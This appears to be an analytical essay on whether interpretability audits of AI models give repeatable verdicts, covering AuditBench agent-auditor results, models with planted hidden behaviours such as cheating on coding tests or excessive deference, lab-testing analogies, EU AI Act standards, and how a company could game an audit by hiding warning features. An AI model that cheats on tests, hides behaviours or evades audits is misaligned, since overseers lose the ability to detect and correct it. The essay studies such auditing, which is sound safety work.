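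The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58% with the best additional tool, in which a helper model writes many fragments of text for the target to continue. That tool needed no access to the target's activations. SAEs made little difference overall, although interpretability tools had been important to winning Anthropic's earlier game.

An average of 58% is compatible with very different levels of agreement. Every run might succeed on 58% of the models and fail on the rest, in which case the runs never disagree. Or each run might have a 58% chance on every model, in which case two runs split 49% of the time. Individual cases are more informative. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The table converts the number of successful runs on that model into the share of pairs of runs with each outcome:

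| Access | Successful runs, of 16 | Both succeed | Only one succeeds | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 | 0% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Chat and SAE features | 8 | 23% | 53% | 23% |
| Chat and activation oracle | 14 | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 15 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words. In scaffolded prefilling, a helper model writes questions and the first words of the answers, and the target model completes the answers.

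SAE features made the agent far more likely to find the behaviour, but they also left the runs evenly split. All the runs used the same published SAE and labels, and the tool took features from the same 50 prompts each time, so the split came from what the agent did with that evidence, not from the dictionary. In another case, SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was directly relevant to a model that cheats on coding tests, but agents mostly went on to ask generic questions about puzzles. Standardising dictionaries would not affect this source of disagreement.

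Auditors with different tools also tend to miss different things. The chat-only agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs across four models, but found excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Another agent could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in long conversations. It found the concern for animals in 37 runs but the deference in 41. Agents with transcripts explored less on their own and often pursued ideas from the transcripts.

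These figures measure repeatability, since the 16 runs share one language model, one set of instructions and one budget. Two firms with different staff and methods would probably differ more. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and stronger agents might find the behaviours more consistently.

The scoring is also generous, because a run with nine wrong guesses and one right one counts as a success. A client with that list would not know which item to believe. Two successful runs could agree on one behaviour and disagree about the rest.

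Some failures may not be the auditor's error. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3 14B, a smaller model, behave as documented. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the intended behaviour more strongly than the original Llama, but two auditors could still reasonably disagree about a behaviour that appears only occasionally.

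Benchmark scores can also change between versions of the benchmark. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The current AuditBench paper reports 58% for its own best tool, which would almost close the gap. The difference is probably because Sheshadri and colleagues found a bug in the training data of some models, retrained them and repeated every experiment.

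### Many analysts, one dataset

Competent analysts disagree in other fields too. In a 2018 study summarised by Bertran and colleagues, 29 teams analysed the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Mahale's formula gives a flip rate of 0.44 for that split. The circuit statement with only two possible values had a flip rate of 0.40, so the circuit analyses were about as consistent on it as the human teams were on their question. The comparison is rough, because the teams chose their own methods while Mahale ran every combination equally often. The referee study would also fail the filability rule at a tolerance of 20%, since only 69% of teams gave the most common answer.

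Bertran and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents on three datasets, including the one on referees. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, and a separate AI reviewer rejected runs with invented results or unsound methods. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. Even among these, agents reached opposite conclusions about the same quantity from the same data. On a question about television news and political views, the estimated effects ranged from negative to positive, depending on decisions such as which other variables to include and whether to combine survey years.

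The agents' instructions also affected the conclusions. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, some that it was plausible, and others to look for analyses that support it. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the instructions that most strongly encouraged a search for support than under the most sceptical ones. Most of this difference came from telling agents to look for support, while telling them only how plausible the hypothesis was had a modest effect.

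The reviewer rejected more than half of the runs instructed to seek support and about a fifth of the others, but the shift persisted among the runs it approved. Checking analyses for errors therefore gives limited protection when an auditor has a reason to prefer one verdict, because there may well be a defensible analysis that supports it.

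## Could a standard specify a procedure that gives two auditors the same verdict?

Laboratories that test food, water or blood also get different results from identical samples, and have had decades to work out how to deal with this. They evaluate a method through an interlaboratory study, in which many laboratories apply it to copies of one sample. In a proficiency test, an organiser evaluates a laboratory by sending it a sample whose true value only the organiser knows.

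### How laboratories measure disagreement

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, treats each result $y$ as a sum of three parts:

$$y = m + B + e .$$

Here $m$ is the average over all laboratories, $B$ is the amount by which one laboratory's results tend to differ from that average, and $e$ is the random error of a single measurement. If $B$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma_L$ and $e$ one of $\sigma_r$, then results from different laboratories have a standard deviation of $\sigma_R$, where

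$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_r^2 .$$

Suppose $\sigma_r$ is 3 and $\sigma_L$ is 4, so $\sigma_R$ is 5. In 95% of cases, two results from one laboratory will differ by less than about 2.8 times 3, or 8.4, and two results from different laboratories by less than 14. If every laboratory measures the sample 100 times and reports the average, the random error shrinks to 0.3, but the averages still have a standard deviation of 4.01 across laboratories, because $B$ is the same each time a laboratory repeats the measurement.

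In an interpretability audit, seeds and random draws of prompts contribute mostly to $e$, while the auditor's preferred settings, training text and habits contribute to $B$. An auditor who retrains a dictionary ten times therefore learns about $e$ but nothing about $B$. Mahale's results suggest that $B$ can be much larger than $e$, since two circuit analyses were far more likely to agree when they shared a metric, while sharing a seed made almost no difference.

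Many verdicts are yes or no, and these formulas don't suit them well. Microbiologists testing for a bacterium use two simpler measures. Accordance is the chance that two tests of identical samples in one laboratory give the same answer, and concordance is the same chance for two different laboratories. In AuditBench, the agent with SAE features had an accordance of 47% on the model that was sceptical of AI regulation. To measure concordance, several firms would have to audit the same models with their own staff and tools. Nobody seems to have done this for interpretability, and the closest example so far is Anthropic's game with four human teams.

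In a proficiency test, the organiser compares a laboratory's result $x$ with the known value $X$:

$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma_p},$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a $z$ between -2 and 2 is satisfactory and one beyond 3 in either direction is not. If the true value is 50 and $\sigma_p$ is 5, a laboratory that reports 66 has a $z$ of 3.2 and fails. It fails even if it gets 66 every time and a second laboratory gets 66 too.

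Auditors of AI models can work from identical copies of a model, which never spoil as a chemist's samples can. But a chemist can make a sample with a known true value by dissolving a weighed amount of lead in clean water, while nobody can list all the features in a language model. The auditors' known samples therefore have to be models in which researchers have planted a behaviour.

### What the law and existing standards require

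The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems, such as those for remote biometric identification, to draw up technical documentation. The Act's *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" (point 2(b)) and an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers (the organisations that use a system) interpret its outputs (point 2(e)). Point 2(e) refers to Article 13, which covers the information that companies must give deployers.

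Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of such evidence, but a company could probably comply without it. The "general logic" appears among the design specifications, alongside the main design choices and what the system optimises for, and a developer can describe all of these without examining the trained network. Point 2(e) concerns helping users interpret outputs, which a confidence score or a good manual might do. Annex IV requires companies to document their test procedures and metrics, and to list the harmonised standards they applied or, if they applied none, to describe their own solutions in detail. It doesn't mention features, circuits or probes, and it sets no limit on how far two analyses may differ.

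Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in certain decisions about them. It also doesn't specify a method for producing them, and explaining one decision to one person is different from auditing a model.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the documentation requirements and Article 13. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. One stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Article 86 wasn't postponed, but the rules it relies on to define high-risk systems were, so the right it grants may have little practical effect before December 2027.

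CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, are responsible for the missing standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard before deciding whether to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If the reference is published, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

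The JTC 21 projects closest to interpretability are still drafts. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists logging, transparency and human oversight as three parts of one standard in development. The German standards body DIN (2026) took public comments on the human oversight part until 7 October 2026. The abstract for the transparency part, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors, but no test method. JTC 21 has finished a quality management standard, CEN's *EN 18286* (2026), but its catalogue entry still marks it as not harmonised.

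The Commission has endorsed a code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The code is voluntary, and according to the amending regulation, codes of this kind give no presumption of conformity. Even a very detailed code of this kind therefore couldn't oblige two auditors to use the same procedure.

Outside the EU, ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability and interpretability. It describes itself as a "non-exhaustive taxonomy and list of approaches", from which readers choose according to their purpose. The list includes removing a component to see what changes. Auditors are among the intended readers, and two of them could both follow the document yet use entirely different methods. The draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated that March has an annex on concerns and limitations, with headings on confirmation bias, over-interpretation,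 persuasive explanations, privacy and information overload, but none on variation between runs or between analysts.

So a regulator who wanted two auditors to reach the same verdict would have to look elsewhere for a procedure. The verdict should also be correct, and the audited company shouldn't be able to change it by tailoring its model or its choices to the test. The proposals below do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

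### One public dictionary

The simplest standard would name one dictionary for each model, including its seed and labels, and require every auditor to use it. Auditors would then agree on which features exist, but they could still reach different verdicts. The evenly split AuditBench runs, for example, all used the same SAE and the same labels.

A shared choice can produce agreement that looks like a discovery. For example, Paulo and Belrose pointed out that the shared seed behind Gemma Scope's first release probably helped other researchers match features between neighbouring layers.

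A shared seed can create matches because the feature at a given position starts in the same direction in every dictionary of the same shape. Suppose that training turns two such features away from their common start until each has a cosine of 0.84 with it, and that they turn in unrelated directions. Their cosine with each other is then

$$0.84^2 \approx 0.71 ,$$

so they count as a shared feature although they have learned nothing in common. This probably doesn't explain all the matches in Gemma Scope, because neighbouring layers do hold similar information and long training can move features further from their start. But a reader who didn't know about the seed had no way to allow for it.

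Auditors who use the same fixed dictionary also share its gaps. If the dictionary was trained on web text and has no single feature for refusal, every auditor will fail to find one, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that the model lacks one.

The design is also easy to manipulate if the audited company trains the dictionary. Suppose that a warning feature appears in 75% of runs. A company that trains ten dictionaries has a chance of

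$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$$

of getting at least one without the feature, and it could publish that one. A regulator could prevent this by drawing the seed at random after the company has submitted its final model. The draw has to come after the submission, because a company that already has the official dictionary could in principle keep adjusting the model until the warning feature stays silent while the behaviour remains.

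A public dictionary is still useful for checking someone's calculations, but it is a poor basis for a verdict.

### Several seeds and a voting rule

A standard could instead fix the training text, dictionary width, sparsity and number of tokens, and require each auditor to train several dictionaries with different seeds. It would also need a rule for combining their results into one verdict. An illustrative calculation shows how much the verdict depends on that rule.

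Suppose that a model has a dangerous behaviour, and that a warning feature for it appears in each run with probability $p = 0.75$, independently of the other runs. Two auditors who train one dictionary each will agree if both find the feature or both miss it:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625 .$$

If each training run has an independent 75% chance of finding a feature, two auditors who each train one dictionary agree on whether the feature is present 62.5% of the time. If each auditor instead trains five dictionaries and raises the alarm when any of them contains the feature, an auditor misses it only if all five runs do. The probability of that is $0.25^5$, or about 0.001, so the two auditors agree 99.8% of the time.

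On a harmless model the same rule makes things worse. Suppose that a spurious feature, which merely looks like the warning, appears in 5% of runs. Auditors with one run each agree 90.5% of the time, almost always because both clear the model. With five runs, each auditor has a

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.226$$

chance of a false alarm, and agreement falls to 65%.

More generally, if the rule requires the feature in at least $t$ of five runs, an auditor raises the alarm with probability

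$$Q = \sum_{j=t}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{5-j},$$

and two auditors agree with probability $Q^2 + (1-Q)^2$. The rules compare as follows:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Dangerous model: alarm | Dangerous model: auditors agree | Harmless model: alarm | Harmless model: auditors agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature in a single run | 75% | 62.5% | 5% | 90.5% |
| In at least one of five runs | 99.9% | 99.8% | 22.6% | 65.0% |
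| In at least two of five | 98.4% | 96.9% | 2.3% | 95.6% |
| In at least three of five | 89.6% | 81.4% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Requiring a feature to appear in two runs out of five works well on both models, but only for these particular probabilities. If the real feature appeared in 25% of runs, two auditors using that rule would agree 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A harmless model may also have more than one spurious feature. With 20 independent ones, the same rule's false alarm rate rises from 2.3% to 37%, and agreement again falls to 54%. A standard would therefore have to limit how many features an auditor may count as a warning, and require the auditor to name them before looking.

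The average in Gerasimov and colleagues' runs on GPT-2 was close to 0.75, but few features were near that average. Any of these rules works for a feature that appears in nearly every run, but none works for a real feature that appears in 5% of runs, because voting cannot distinguish it from a spurious feature that appears equally often. This is a serious weakness in a search for rare dangerous behaviour, since rare features match worst between seeds.

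A standard could also allow a third verdict, "undecided". For example, the feature could count as present if it appears in at least four of five runs, absent if it appears in at most one, and undecided otherwise. With $p = 0.75$, two auditors would then reach opposite verdicts only 2% of the time, but 35% of audits would end undecided. Whether such an audit is worth paying for depends on how much harm an error would do. A regulator deciding on a dangerous system might well prefer an undecided verdict to a contradiction discovered a year later.

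All these figures assume independent runs. Using the same recipe removes disagreement caused by different settings, but every auditor then shares the recipe's errors. If it prescribes too few active features, for example, running more seeds can't reveal the mistake, just as 100 measurements in one laboratory can't reveal $B$.

This design gives the audited company less scope to influence the verdict, provided that the regulator draws the seeds late and someone other than the company writes the recipe. A company that helped write the recipe could still argue for a width or a training text that happens to hide an awkward feature in its own models.

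### Models with planted behaviours

A standard could also let auditors choose their own methods and test their verdicts. The organiser would give each auditor a set of models, some with a planted behaviour and some without, and certify the auditors who tell the two kinds apart. This proficiency test is the only one of these designs that directly checks whether verdicts are correct.

However, a planted behaviour may be much easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that this narrow training leaves a conspicuous trace. Amplifying the average difference between the activations of the altered and original models is often enough to reveal the behaviour. Mixing unrelated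 text into the training data weakened the effect.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each, based on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, to have one of three harmless quirks. These were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. The researchers used seven training methods. In six, they trained a finished model further on example conversations, documents that mention the quirk, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with and without unrelated data. In the seventh, they added the quirk to the data used in one stage of OLMo's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice.

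A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all had rates within 6 percentage points of the version with integrated training. On average, the quirks appeared in only 0.14% of responses to unrelated prompts.

How easily four interpretability tools found a quirk varied greatly with the training method, the quirk, the base model and how the researchers had generated the data. The integrated versions were often among the hardest to interpret, and models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally even harder. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods changed with the tool and the quirk. SAEs gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main comparison.

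Small models with harmless quirks may not be a good guide to large models with dangerous ones. But the result only has to hold sometimes to cause trouble for a certificate. Suppose that an auditor finds 90% of the behaviours in the test and never raises a false alarm, but would find only 30% of those that arise naturally. The auditor then examines a model that is as likely as not to have a hidden behaviour, and finds nothing. A client who trusts the 90% would put the remaining risk at

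$$\frac{0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 9\%, \qquad \text{when it is really} \qquad \frac{0.7}{1 + 0.7} \approx 41\% .$$

Two certified auditors might both wrongly clear the model. An organiser could reduce this risk by planting behaviours in several ways and reporting a separate score for each. The separate scores would at least show which auditors' scores drop sharply on the integrated versions.

The test also has to be large. To show with 95% confidence that an auditor finds more than 95% of planted behaviours, the auditor would have to find 59 in a row, because

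$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.05 .$$

AuditBench has 56 models but 14 behaviours, and models that share a behaviour aren't independent tests. An organiser would also need harmless models to measure false alarms, and a fresh set for every round.

A company would find it hard to tune its own model to a test of its auditors, but it could look for a certified auditor who is bad at detecting the kind of behaviour its model has. If the organiser wanted test models as large as the company's own, the company might be the only one able to supply them, and it could supply ones that are easy to audit.

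### Publishing how the verdict varies

Mahale's filability rule instead requires a company to publish how often its statement still holds under other defensible settings. Readers can then see how much agreement to expect between two auditors, though the rule doesn't make them agree. It could fit into the Act without a change in the law, because Annex IV already requires companies to document test procedures and metrics, and to describe their own solutions where no harmonised standard applies.

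Disclosure alone does little to ensure that findings are correct. An error shared by all the listed settings won't show up as variation, so the company would also have to publish the results of negative controls. These controls need care. In Mahale's data, random circuits gave more consistent statements than real ones when all sizes were pooled, with flip rates of 0.68 and 0.73 respectively. The order reversed only when Mahale compared circuits of equal size. Mahale therefore wants every pooled figure published with its breakdown by size. Without the breakdown, a company's pooled figures could mislead readers even if they were accurate.

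A company can still leave inconvenient settings off its list, but a regulator can at least check the arithmetic cheaply. Suppose that a company claims that 95% of its specifications give the same statement. The regulator draws ten of them at random, has an independent laboratory run them, and accepts the claim if at least nine give the declared statement. An honest company passes with a probability of

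$$0.95^{10} + 10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{9} \approx 0.91 ,$$

while a company whose true share is 60% passes about 5% of the time. Ten runs are affordable even where thousands aren't.

### Combining them

These designs have different weaknesses, so a standard could use several together. It could admit only auditors who had passed a test on planted behaviours, with a separate score for each way of planting them. The regulator would draw the seeds only after the company had submitted its final model. Two auditors would each follow the common recipe with their own seeds, and at least one would repeat the main finding with a different family of SAEs or a different method. Both auditors would publish what changed between runs.

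Two auditors following the same procedure could probably reach the same verdict most of the time on a narrow question, such as whether removing a named feature makes a model refuse less often. The claim that a model has no hidden objective is harder to settle, because no procedure lists everything an auditor would have to search for. Auditors also can't estimate their chance of missing something from tests with planted behaviours, which may be unusually easy to find. No one can currently measure enough to justify a standard that offers a pass mark for that claim.

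### Standardise now or wait?

Lan and colleagues argue that interpretability should start moving towards common standards for experiments now. They think the field benefited from its informal beginnings but has built up enough experience to make the change. Without common standards, they expect the field to fill up with studies of uncertain quality, and people responsible for medical or financial systems to leave good findings unused because nobody can certify them. Barez and colleagues also see a need for standardised evaluation and propose a common framework for judging claims about mechanisms.

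Lan and colleagues first want a system of continuous review. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts, criticisms and partial results on a shared platform, where others could comment on or revise them at any time. Experienced researchers would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. The system would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that when one of them does not hold up, everyone can see which other claims are in doubt.

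Such a platform might catch cases like Gemma Scope's seed. The seed mattered for other people's results, but the information came to light through a private exchange between two groups. Lan and colleagues complain that useful knowledge like this sits in private correspondence, chat servers and old forum threads. With a record of dependencies, the platform could have warned anyone who had matched features across those dictionaries.

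The sample guidelines are sensible but far from a procedure. They recommend running a method on null baselines, such as random models, and checking that its results get worse. For circuits, they recommend trying several sets of prompts and tracking how the outcome changes. For SAEs, they recommend checking that a feature doesn't miss cases because of absorption. None of these checks has a numerical threshold, so two auditors could both find that a probe does slightly better on the trained model than on a random one, and disagree about whether the difference is large enough.

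Lan and colleagues also give reasons to wait. They write that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice, and that guidelines shouldn't become checklists, since passing one can give a false sense of rigour. Szablewski and colleagues doubt that current planted-behaviour models are valid stand-ins for the real thing. Anyone who built a certificate around those models today might reward the wrong tools.

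The recent history of SAEs is a reason for caution about writing specific methods into a standard. A committee writing a procedure in 2024 might well have prescribed web text and fewer than 100 active features, since those were common choices. Later work suggests that SAEs with those settings can represent refusal poorly and may mix up correlated concepts. Auditors across Europe would now be agreeing with one another because they all used those settings, and the committee would have to revise the standard to change them.

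But waiting also has drawbacks. The requirements for high-risk systems take effect in a year even if nobody has agreed on how to produce the evidence, and without a standard, each company will describe its own solution in its own way. The EU has already postponed the dates once because standards were late. The same pressure has led CEN and CENELEC to change how they work. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that some AI standards can skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well, and calls this exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the change could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. That dispute is about AI standards in general, but rushing a standard would be particularly bad for interpretability, where there is less consensus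 to begin with.

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate what auditors must report from how they must reach a verdict. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME, which sets the minimum that biologists must report for others to interpret and repeat a microarray experiment. These experiments measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. An equivalent for audits could require the seeds, the training text, every setting the auditor tried, the results that failed, and the scores on random controls. These requirements don't depend on which kind of SAE is best, so there is little reason to wait. The recipe, the voting rule and the pass mark do depend on it, so fixing them in law now would be a mistake.

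However, continuous review doesn't fit easily with regulation. A company needs to know which rules applied on the day it filed its documents, and it can't comply with a text that anybody may revise at any time. The regulator would have to adopt dated editions of the guidelines and state how long each is valid. CEN and CENELEC's fast track already works a little like this. When there is no final vote, comments from the public enquiry go into the next version, which the committee starts on as soon as it has published the current one.
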